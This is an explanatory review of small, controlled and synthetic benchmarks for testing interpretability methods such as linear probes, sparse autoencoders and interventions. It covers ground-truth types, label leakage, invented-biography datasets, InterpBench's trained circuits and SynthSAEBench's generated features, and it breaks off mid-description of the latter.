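# Small controlled synthetic benchmarks for testing interpretability and concept-probing methods

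## What is tested, and what makes a benchmark small, controlled or synthetic

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. One large branch looks for concepts in the numbers that a language model produces while it processes text. A concept is a property or relation that people have defined, such as "written in French" or "birth city". Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods for finding concepts. A benchmark is a fixed collection of inputs, models and scoring rules. Many of these benchmarks are small or synthetic on purpose, meaning that their builders chose a short list of concepts or used a known procedure to generate the questions, the facts or even the network.

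Researchers build these benchmarks because they have no record of what a trained language model represents internally, or where. Suppose a method reports that a model represents "birth city" at its sixth layer. It is easy to check whether the model can name someone's birthplace by comparing its answer with a record. No such record exists for the claim about layer six, because the model learned from a mass of text and nobody assigned "birth city" a place in it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of judging such reports to "the absence of ground truth" and lists the stand-ins that researchers use, such as a classifier's accuracy on examples kept out of its training. These stand-ins measure how well a method performs its own task, which it can do well while still describing the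 network wrongly.

### Activations and layers

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f is the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, usually written h. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still common in small experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A six-token question therefore produces 72 activations, or about 55,000 unlabelled numbers.

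Examining one neuron at a time often reveals little, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Rai and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds both to French text and to text in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) and letting the directions overlap slightly. Most methods therefore look for directions. A direction that the model uses to represent something is called a feature, whether or not any method has found it. "Birth city" is a concept regardless of what happens inside GPT-2, so finding out whether GPT-2 has a feature for it takes experiments.

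### Three kinds of method

The simplest method is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from an activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one to each layer of several image classifiers. Their probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b holds one offset for each, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For six biographical relations in GPT-2, W would have six rows of 768 weights. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network alone, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

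A successful probe supports the claim that the layer contains information about the concept in a form that a linear rule can recover. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so high accuracy shows that the activation correlates with the property, but not whether the model's predictions depend on that property. A probe could recover "birth city" perfectly at layer six even if the later layers don't use it.

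Probes need a list of concepts and labelled examples of each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns h into a code z, for instance by z = ReLU(W′h + b′), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of z gives the amount of that direction in the activation. Researchers call one such unit a latent. Training minimises

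‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error favours a faithful reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the absolute values in z multiplied by a weight λ, favours codes with few active latents. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the encoder could copy the activation across, because z is longer than h, often by more than ten times. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest entries of z.

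Calling an SAE successful is a stronger claim than calling a probe successful, because the SAE's dictionary should consist of the model's own features, with one latent for each. The latents have no labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a name. Since the training objective doesn't refer to human concepts, "birth city" may be spread over many latents, or may share one with something unrelated. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds labels to the training. It reserves one latent, a "slot", for each of six biographical relations and trains it to respond to that relation. Because the researchers created the slot, its existence does not show that the model has a matching feature.

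Both methods read activations. An intervention changes one while the model runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. The usual form is

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. The direction can come from a row of a probe's weights or from a column of an SAE's decoder. It can also be the difference between the average activation on texts that contain the concept and the average on texts that do not. In a swap test, the researcher asks "Where was Ada born?", adds the direction for "university", and counts a success if the model names the university that Ada attended. Naming some other university does not count under the strict version of the test.

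Researchers can also replace an activation. Rai and colleagues describe running a model on "The capital city of France is" and on "The capital city of Italy is", then rerunning the France prompt with one component's activation copied from the Italy run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component contributes to the answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest track that used interventions for scoring. Entrants submitted a location in a model and a way of translating the activation there into concepts. The organisers then intervened on the concept and measured whether the model's behaviour changed as expected.

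A successful intervention supports a causal claim, which neither a probe's accuracy nor an SAE's reconstruction can do alone. However, the altered activation may be unlike any that occurred in training, and Rai and colleagues warn that a drop in performance can then result from this mismatch rather than from losing the component's contribution. Also, a model's response to an added direction does not show that the model produces that direction itself when answering ordinary questions.

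### Three kinds of ground truth

"Ground truth" can refer to different things in this field, and a benchmark may have one kind without the others. For example, a researcher might invent a person named Ada, write in a table that she was born in Boston and works in Chicago, and use the table to produce the question "Where was Ada born?"

Label truth is knowledge of which concept each input has. Here it is complete, because the program that wrote the question had to select a concept. It selected "birth city", so the right answer is Boston. The same table shows that if a swap pushes the model towards "work city", the answer should be Chicago. Label truth is therefore enough to score both a probe and a swap test.

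Feature truth is knowledge of which directions in the activations encode which things. The table doesn't provide it for Ada's question, because the labels are the same however the network encodes "birth city". The network might have a single direction for it. It might instead have one direction for "place", which is also used for "work city", and another for "birth", which is also used for "birth date". The second network has no separate feature for "birth city", yet it could answer every question correctly, and a linear probe could reach full accuracy by adding the two directions together.

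Mechanism truth is knowledge of which computation uses those directions. In the Ada example, this would mean knowing which attention heads and feed-forward layers combine "Where" with "born", which of them retrieve what the model stored about her, and how the model then produces "Boston". Researchers call such a path a circuit, meaning the part of the network's computational graph that implements a given behaviour. Two networks can give the same answers through different circuits.

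Ordinary language models lack the last two kinds of truth, and researchers agree on this even when they draw opposite lessons from it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating SAEs remains an open problem because there is no true set of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) agrees and adds that without the true features, nobody can diagnose why an SAE scores badly. On circuits, *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) observes that a procedure for checking a proposed circuit would itself need to be checked against known circuits, which the models of interest do not provide.

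A benchmark can provide ground truth for features without providing it for mechanisms, and vice versa. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations directly from chosen directions, so they know every feature, but there is no network and so no mechanism to find. Gupta and colleagues train transformers to follow known algorithms, so they know which attention head performs which step, but they leave the directions inside each head to be determined by training.

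### Size is one property and artificiality another

Researchers often speak of "small synthetic benchmarks" as though the two adjectives belonged together. They vary separately.

A benchmark's size is the number of concepts it covers. A small benchmark usually rests on an ontology, which is a fixed list of concepts and the entities and relations they apply to. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as a finite inventory of links between entities, and their biography task has six: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A fixed list lets researchers count confusions between its items, but it leaves out anything its designer did not think of.

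A benchmark is synthetic if a known procedure generated at least one part of it, even if the rest is ordinary. That part may be the text, as when a template such as "Where was [name] born?" is filled in a thousand times, or the facts, as with invented people whose details appear nowhere on the internet. It may also be the activations, sampled from a formula, or the network itself.

Some models fall in between. Gupta and colleagues call transformers "semi-synthetic" when they are trained normally by gradient descent but under constraints that force them to implement a known algorithm. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term, for a set of 84 such circuits with 163 annotations of what individual components do. The paper uses this set to test whether AI agents can write correct explanations.

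Control is a third property, separate from artificiality. In a controlled comparison, the researcher decides what differs between two inputs and holds everything else fixed. For example, "Where was Ada born?" and "Where was Ben born?" differ only in the person. Templates make such matched pairs easy to produce, but generated text is not automatically controlled. In AxBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, one language model wrote the texts that contain a concept and another wrote most of those that lack it, so the two groups can differ in style as well as in concept. A controlled benchmark can also use an ordinary language model instead of an artificial network. *RAVEL* (2024), for example, tests whether methods can isolate single attributes of an entity in Llama2-7B.

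Four benchmarks illustrate how little size and artificiality have to do with each other.

| Benchmark | Size | Text and facts | Activations | Network | Truth known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE biographies, Yang and colleagues | 6 relations | Template questions about invented people | Computed by the network | GPT-2, fine-tuned on the invented facts | Label |
| AxBench, Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts per task | Text written by language models | Computed by the network | Gemma-2, an ordinary Google model | Label |
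| InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues | 86 networks, one task each | Mostly randomly sampled inputs | Computed by the network | Semi-synthetic | Mechanism |
| SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 features | None | Sampled from a formula | None | Feature |

A benchmark's size does not show how artificial it is. The most artificial one here has no text and no network, and it is by far the largest. AxBench is large and uses synthetic text, but it studies a model that people actually use. A benchmark can also have few tasks without being a toy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and is intended as a lasting standard for the field.

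Comparing these sizes directly is misleading because they count different kinds of things. The six relations are ones a person would recognise and could list from memory. The 500 concepts in an AxBench task are short descriptions in ordinary language, taken from lists of labels for SAE latents. The 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench are directions with firing probabilities but no meaning. Success on all 16,384 is therefore some evidence that a method can separate overlapping directions, but it doesn't show whether the method can distinguish a birthplace from a workplace.

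Researchers deal with the lack of known correct answers in three ways. Yang and colleagues use a small ontology and generate the questions, so that every label and the correct answer after every swap are certain. Gupta and colleagues build the network, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build the features, because only constructed objects come with a record of their internals. Wu and colleagues test hundreds of concepts in ordinary models, on the view that only a realistic setting can show whether a method is a serious alternative to prompting or finetuning.

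## The case for a small fixed ontology and generated questions

A short list of concepts and generated questions makes it easier to tell why a probe succeeds. Suppose a probe can tell birth-city questions from work-city questions collected from the web. The model may represent the two relations differently, but the two sets of questions may also use different words, concern different kinds of people, or have answers that the model memorised along with the questions. A researcher who writes the program that generates the questions can vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do with collected text.

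Supporters claim several advantages for this design. Every question has an unambiguous label, and the wording can vary while the relation stays the same. Researchers know in advance which answer a successful intervention should produce. If they invent the facts, the model cannot have learned them anywhere else. Testing a short list of relations exhaustively also takes little compute. A linear probe for six relations in the smallest GPT-2 has about 4,600 weights, so researchers can train one at every layer and repeat this with other settings.

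### Three invented people and two relations

A toy version shows what each choice achieves. The facts are these:

| Person | Birth city | Work city |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Torvik | Boston | Chicago |
| Ben Oskary | Chicago | Denver |
| Cleo Marrand | Denver | Boston |

A program inserts each name into three pairs of wordings:

| Use | Birth city | Work city |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Where was Ada born? | Where does Ada work? |
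| Training | In which city was Ada born? | In which city does Ada work? |
| Held out | Name the city where Ada was born. | Name the city where Ada works. |

This gives 18 questions, 12 for training a probe and 6 for testing it. The probe has to predict from the model's activations which relation a question is about.

The invented names ensure that a model has not already memorised the answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain the problem with Abraham Lincoln. A model trained on internet text may know his birthplace from a biography, or the question and its answer may have appeared together in its training data. Deleting the question from that data does not rule this out, because a version in French or broken English may remain. Since nobody has written about Ada Torvik, the researcher has to teach the model the table, either by training on it or by putting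 it in the prompt, and so knows what the model has seen.

Balancing the questions keeps the names and answers from giving away the relation. Each person appears equally often with both relations, so the name doesn't help the probe. Each city is the correct answer once for each relation, so a probe that had learned to detect "Boston" instead of the relation would score 50%, which is chance. If everyone had been born in Boston and worked in Chicago, the same probe would have scored 100% and looked like a detector of "birth city".

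The same table can be used to score a swap test from "birth city" to "work city", but with only three cities, a random answer would pass a third of the time, so a real benchmark needs more cities. Allen-Zhu and Li gave most of their attributes between 100 and 1,000 possible values.

The held-out wordings test whether a probe relies on memorised phrasing. A probe could score perfectly on the first training pair by recognising the opening "Where was". Both held-out questions open with "Name the city where", so a probe can't tell them apart by their opening words.

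The probe might still be detecting only the word "born", which occurs in every birth-city question, including the held-out one. Every work-city question contains a form of "work" instead, so such a probe would get all six test questions right. This problem is called label leakage because the wording reveals the label. Synonyms help less than one might expect, since models tend to give related words similar vectors, and a question with no word for the relation would have no right answer. Mentioning both relations in every question works better. "Name Ada's birthplace, not her workplace" and "Name Ada's workplace, not her birthplace" contain the same words in a different order, so a probe that registers only which words are present would score 50%.

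### How the design developed

An early version used captioned photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much an image classifier relies on a concept such as "striped". They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped images from its activations on random ones, and took the vector v perpendicular to the boundary. They called it a concept activation vector. For an image x and a class k such as "zebra", they then computed

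S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation and h is the score that the rest of the network gives to class k. A positive S(x) means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The method's final measure, called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the fraction of images in the class for which S(x) is positive.

To check TCAV scores, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose reliance on a concept was already known. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name at the bottom of each, and replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy should stay high only if the network can use the picture.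 For cabs, the networks relied on the picture whatever the share of wrong captions, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied on the picture more as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture also rose.

Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps of these networks, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. People using the maps identified the more important of the two cues 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The ground truth was only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that used both cues could do well without captions and still rely on them when they were present. Even so, ordinary photographs could hardly have exposed the problem with the maps, because nobody would have known which cue mattered more to the network.

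This was a test of methods. Researchers built most of the later question sets to test models instead, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Researchers test what a model knows by marking its answers, but they test a probe or an SAE by marking what it reads from the activations, and use the model's answers only to confirm that the model knows the facts. The question sets are relevant to both uses because their builders had to work out how a right answer can arise for the wrong reason.

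Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, generated multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a hand-made database of about 117,000 English concepts linked by relations such as "is a type of". Their ontology was fixed but far from small. They kept the question templates constant and varied the number of links between the concept and the answer, and the closeness of the wrong options. For example, the answer to one question was that counting is a type of reciting, and one wrong option was "spell", which WordNet lists as another type of reciting. Questions with close options were much harder. In one comparison, a question-answering model built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 88% with random wrong options and 64% with some of the closest ones. The same should hold for probes, since "birth city" is harder to separate from "work city" than from random text.

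Richardson and Sabharwal also looked for clues in the answer options by training models that never saw the question. With five options, such a model should score about 20% if the options contain no clues. On an early version of their dictionary questions, it scored 56%. Part of the cause was that some wrong definitions came from dictionary entries without example sentences, and once the researchers removed these, the score fell to between 32% and 35%. On questions that ask what something is a type of, the strongest options-only models still scored between 54% and 64% after several rounds of filtering. Richardson and Sabharwal could not find out why, so people who write a question generator can evidently still miss clues that it puts into the questions.

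Unfamiliar wording can lower a model's score by hiding knowledge that the model has. After further training on only 100 generated questions, RoBERTa's score on one group of questions rose from 59% to 77%, which suggests that the format had caused some of its errors. Asking many questions about each concept also showed that the model's answers were inconsistent. After training on up to 3,000 questions that ask for a more specific type of something, it answered 81% of such questions correctly, but it answered every question correctly for only 37% of the concepts. Richardson and Sabharwal concluded that answers alone are limited evidence of what a model knows, and recommended combining such tests with analysis of internal representations.

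Since WordNet describes the real world, a model may already know its contents. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, removed this possibility by inventing the concepts. Each prompt in their question set, PrOntoQA, gives the model a chain of concepts three to ten rules long, with statements such as "Every dumpus is not hot", and asks whether a statement about an individual named Alex follows. They used one rule of deduction throughout and varied the number of steps, the order of the statements and whether the ontology was fictional, "true" or "false". True ontologies used real concepts correctly, while false ones arranged real concepts at random, producing statements such as "All mammals are cats". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, did about equally well on fictional and false ontologies and much better on true ones, where going from three steps to five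 did not lower its accuracy. A test that used only true ontologies would have overstated the model's reasoning ability, because background knowledge was helping it answer.

PrOntoQA also provides the clearest case of label leakage. In an early version, InstructGPT could predict "true" or "false" almost perfectly without reasoning. If the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, the prompt contained exactly one rule about vertebrates, either "Every mammal is a vertebrate" or its negation, so the model only had to check whether that rule contained "not". Saparov and He fixed this by adding an irrelevant rule with the opposite content, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", at a random place in the prompt, so that looking for "not" no longer gave the answer. Putting both "birthplace" and "workplace" into every question about Ada is the same remedy. *How to think step-by-step* (2024),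 a study of the model internals behind written-out reasoning, has since included one of PrOntoQA's fictional ontologies.

Saparov and He put their invented facts in the prompt, so their questions cannot test how a model stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li put invented facts in the training data, creating 100,000 people and giving each the six attributes that AlignSAE's biographies later used. A program wrote one sentence per attribute, choosing from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on everyone's biography, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. A correct answer about someone in the second half had to come from the biography, since the model had never seen a question about that person.

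Because Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the text, they could change how often and in how many ways it stated a fact without changing the fact. According to their follow-up, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on five differently worded and shuffled biographies of each person answered over 96.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for models trained on a single biography of each. They used nearly linear probes to find out why. With varied biographies, the probes could recover a person's attributes from the activations at the person's name. With single biographies, the models had memorised the text, but the information was spread over the other words. This is strong support for the design, because the facts were the same in both cases and the researchers could trace a difference inside the models to a change they had made in the text.

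The biographies are not perfectly balanced. Work city depends on the employer's headquarters, and so many of the companies are in New York that always guessing New York does well on that attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li plot this guessing score next to their results so that readers can discount it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the dataset, gives as one reason for using such biographies that no fact follows from another, so researchers can separate recall from reasoning. Work city is an exception, because anyone who knows the headquarters of Ada's employer can work out her work city without recalling it.

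A short list of relations can produce a large amount of text. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) extends the biographies to as many as 20 million people. With 50 templates for each of six attributes and the sentences in any order, each person has 50⁶ × 6! possible biographies, or about 11 trillion.

### Four concepts in seven ordinary models

A small set of concepts does not require a small or specially trained model either. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied only four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) but probed for them in seven openly available models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They trained five probes per layer for each concept, or more than 4,000 probes across the models' 216 layers, all on a single graphics processor.

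Abstract concepts don't come with ready-made labels, as birthplaces do, and Abdelwahab and colleagues put most of their work into the examples. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one text that shows the concept and one that does not, both with the original's sentence structure. From *"I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision*, it wrote a text with ambition, *"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently*, and one without, *"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty*. The pairing should stop a probe from using length or sentence structure to tell the texts apart. The researchers also discarded any pair in which either text contained an obvious word stem, such as "ambit" or "aspir" for ambition.

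GPT-4o did not always produce what the researchers had asked for, so they gave it a written definition of the concept and had it relabel every text. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. GPT-4o's labels matched those assigned by hand 98% of the time for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy. The figures for ambition and envy are somewhat inflated, because four annotators labelled those examples and the researchers dropped the ones on which the annotators disagreed or felt unsure. Only one annotator labelled the examples for investigation and democracy. The final sets contain between about 8,300 and 15,400 texts per concept.

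Probes that read the activation at a text's last token reached the following accuracies for ambition, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81% | 91% | 92% |

Abdelwahab and colleagues report similar patterns for the other concepts and models. The smallest model does nearly as well as the largest in the table, which may mean that half a billion parameters are enough to represent ambition, or that the task is easy.

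One of their results supports the second reading. They trained a probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's token vectors before the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token, and it reached 87% accuracy. Word choice alone therefore predicts the label in most cases, despite the paired templates and banned stems. In the example about Jake, the word "aim" may be enough. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the training labels, but this control does not address the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the wording.

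They offer a better defence using longer texts. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept present in only two sentences per story. The last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards, whereas a probe on the running average of all tokens so far did not show this pattern. They infer that the model's computation contributes something that a count of words does not. The comparison is not quite fair, since a running average over a whole story dilutes any single sentence. An average over the current sentence alone would have been a stronger baseline. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that subtle patterns may still leak the label, and that test accuracy may mislead because one model wrote both the training and the test texts.

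### Easy concepts and informative failures

Whoever chooses the concepts also decides how hard the test is. A designer tends to choose relations that people can name, that fit a short template and that the model has clearly learned. A method that finds "birth city" might still miss deception, which is harder to define and no single word expresses.

Supporters can accept this and reply that it makes a method's failure informative. Suppose a model correctly answers both questions about Ada in many wordings. Both use the same name and only the relation differs, so the model's activations must differ in some way that affects its answer. A method that finds no trace of the relation at any layer has missed information that was there, under close to the best conditions it will ever have. It would be odd to trust the same method to detect deception, where even the labels are open to dispute.

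The reply works only if researchers first check that the model knows the facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on single biographies, a linear probe at a person's name does badly because the attribute is not stored there in a usable form. Those models can't answer the questions either, so the low score is a correct finding about the model. Researchers also have to give the method the conditions it needs. Abdelwahab and colleagues say an SAE needs over a billion training examples, so one trained on a few thousand template questions could fail for lack of data.

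When those conditions are met, failing an easy test can seriously weaken a method's claims. The saliency maps failed with only two cues, a picture and a printed word, which is reason enough to doubt that people can read a network's reasons from such maps. TCAV's success on the same photographs supports a weaker conclusion, because few concepts are as easy to tell apart as a cab and a caption.

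## The case for building the model, the features or the hidden variable as well

Labelled questions such as those about Ada provide ground truth only for the labels. Researchers can't use them to determine whether an SAE found the model's own features, or whether the attention heads in a proposed circuit actually perform the computation. To test such claims, researchers need circuits or features that they built themselves.

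The usual substitute is an answer key made by tracing a circuit by hand in an ordinary model. The best-known one concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues checked this key on 10,000 such sentences by replacing the activation of one component at a time with its activation on a different sentence and counting how often the answer changed. It changed 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages leave out the feed-forward step of the first layer, which the people who traced the circuit had not studied. Replacing its activation changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet an automatic method that reported it would score lower against this key.

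### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, was an early way to get a reliable answer key. It translates programs in RASP, a small language, into transformer weights. RASP operations correspond to the two parts of a transformer layer. Some gather information from other positions, as attention does, and the rest work on each position separately, as a feed-forward step does.

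One of the standard Tracr examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. Tracr turns the marking into a feed-forward step and the averaging into an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far. It also reserves separate coordinates of the activation for the marks and for the averages. Researchers therefore know the circuit from the program and don't have to search for it.

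The resulting networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, that they use only a small part of each activation, and that none of their features overlap. A method could find the circuit in such a network by looking for anything nonzero, but would then fail in a trained network, where almost everything is nonzero. Tracr's developers tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, but components that were all zeros stayed all zeros.

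### Training a network to follow the circuit

InterpBench keeps the compiled program as the answer key but trains a new network to follow it. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr's networks usually have one or two, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one, picking the heads at random. They then train the new network using interchange intervention training, which repeats the following steps, shown here for the "x"-counting program.

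1. Draw two inputs, a base such as "a b a b" and a source such as "x b x b".
2. Pick a component of the compiled network, for instance the feed-forward step that marks each "x". Run the network on the base, but replace the marks with those from the source. The attention head now averages 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the output at the last position is 1/2 instead of 0.
3. Make the same replacement in the new network, using the component assigned to the marking step.
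4. Compare the two outputs and adjust the new network's weights to reduce the difference.

If a network passes the test for every pair of inputs and every assigned component, it must carry the marks where the designer wanted them. Training also includes a term that penalises wrong answers when nothing is replaced.

The method has a flaw, however, because it never replaces the values of components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and has three internal components, only the first of which belongs to the circuit. The first computes 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x, and the network outputs their sum, which is always correct. If the base is 1 and the source is 4, replacing the first component's value gives 14, as the intended algorithm requires. But replacing the second component's value gives 8, when the output should have stayed at 5. The second component therefore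 affects the output even though it is outside the circuit, and the training would not detect this.

Gupta, the benchmark's first author, writes in a later account that he called such models "leaky". The inventors of the original method had offered a proof that a network with a perfect training score faithfully implements the intended algorithm, but Gupta argues that the proof holds only if one ignores interventions on the unassigned components. The remedy is a strict version of the training, which also replaces activations in components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the answer. Gupta and his co-authors also tried freezing the outside weights and blocking the training signal to them, but neither worked as well.

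In the 16 compiled tasks that Gupta and colleagues studied in detail, the strict version of the training largely stopped components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. Replacing the activation of any one of these components changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and for most of them it never did. Under the original training, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

They also tried kinds of interference that the training had not used. Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs gave similar results, but replacing it with zeros did not. In a task that compares the number of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the built-in circuit changed the answer 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that the built-in circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers distrust zeros because an activation of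 zero may never occur in normal use.

A harder check is to replace all the outside components with their averages at once. The circuit should still work on its own. In the "x"-counting network, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original and about 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error when the right answers lie between 0 and 1. On the classification tasks, accuracy after this replacement ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the same mismatch with normal activations. Outside components may also cancel each other out or act as backups for each other, which training them one at a time would not prevent. Gupta and colleagues' later training method replaces a random half of the outside components together to discourage backups.

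InterpBench now contains 86 networks, 69 of which its builders added after these tests. For 85 of the 86, the answer key is a compiled program that performs a task such as reversing a sequence or checking whether each number is prime. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that other researchers generated with language models. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John, in which one step detects the repeated name, another passes this on, and the last raises the score of every name except the repeated one.

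### Whether the training spoils the test

The training assigns each step of an algorithm to a chosen component and suppresses the others, which is not how anyone trains a useful language model. A sceptic can therefore object that the network was made to be interpretable, and that a method's success on it may depend on its unusually clean structure.

In reply, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one layer of their network for the "x"-counting task with those of a network trained normally on the same task. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.16 for their network and 6.87 for the compiled one. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because a distribution of weights does not record where each weight sits. Shuffling all the weights in a layer would destroy what it computes but leave the divergence unchanged.

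Their other measurement is more relevant because it concerns how the networks respond to an interpretability method. Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, works backwards from a network's output and discards each connection whose removal changes the output by less than some threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran it at many thresholds on compiled, strictly trained and normally trained networks, and measured how accurate each network remained without the components that ACDC had rejected. Across five tasks, the accuracies of the strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those of the normal ones, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. ACDC also recovered the right components less well in the strictly trained networks than in the compiled ones on almost every task, so testing it only on Tracr's compiled networks would have overstated how well it works.

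One result nonetheless suggests that the training changes what is tested. Removing connections one by one to find a circuit is slow, so some methods estimate the effect of removal from gradients, the slope of the output with respect to small changes inside the network. Edge attribution patching, one such method, did badly on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained until every replacement gave a perfect score, so the method may have failed because of the training. A variant that averages the slope over several intermediate points did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't make every gradient-based method fail.

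InterpBench's second defence is that it offers a worst-case analysis, because a method that can't recover a circuit in a tiny network with one task won't manage it in a large model with thousands. This holds if the tiny network is easier in every respect. A network with unusually flat gradients isn't, at least for methods that rely on gradients, so a poor score for edge attribution patching is less damning than a poor score for ACDC would have been.

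Such networks are also hard to build. Their designers have to specify everything the network should do and, with strict training, everything it shouldn't. Computing time is a smaller problem, as the main networks took only one to eight hours each on a single graphics processor. Gupta's own verdict on whether the work was useful is "Not really. Things don't scale." He says it took far too long to get the method working even on Tracr's programs, and that the number of replacements to consider grows exponentially with a naive approach.

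### Building the features without a network

InterpBench is of little use for testing SAEs. Each of its networks performs one task and has few features, so an SAE has little to separate, and Gupta and colleagues decided not to test any. SAEs are meant for activations in which many features overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate such activations directly. Many SAE papers already included a small experiment of this type, sometimes with fewer than ten features, but each used its own set-up, so nobody could compare the results.

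The overlap comes from superposition. Features whose directions are at right angles can be read without interference, but an activation of 768 numbers has room for only 768 such directions. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, so their directions have to overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this overlap by absolute cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. On average, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.15, so if a feature fires with strength 5, a reading along its closest neighbour can show 0.75 even when the neighbour is silent. About 34 features fire at a time, and each adds a little noise to the readings of the others.

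For N random directions in D dimensions, the similarity to the closest neighbour grows roughly in proportion to

√(ln N / D)

The number of features affects the overlap only through its logarithm. Multiplying 16,384 features by 100 raises the overlap by about a fifth, while halving the number of dimensions raises it by about two-fifths. A wide network can therefore hold a very large number of features with little interference, which is why researchers take superposition in language models seriously.

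Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of the directions that fire, plus a constant:

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is a direction and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero for features that don't fire. A random draw determines which features fire and makes some tend to fire together. The most common feature has a 40% chance of firing and the rarest a 0.05% chance.

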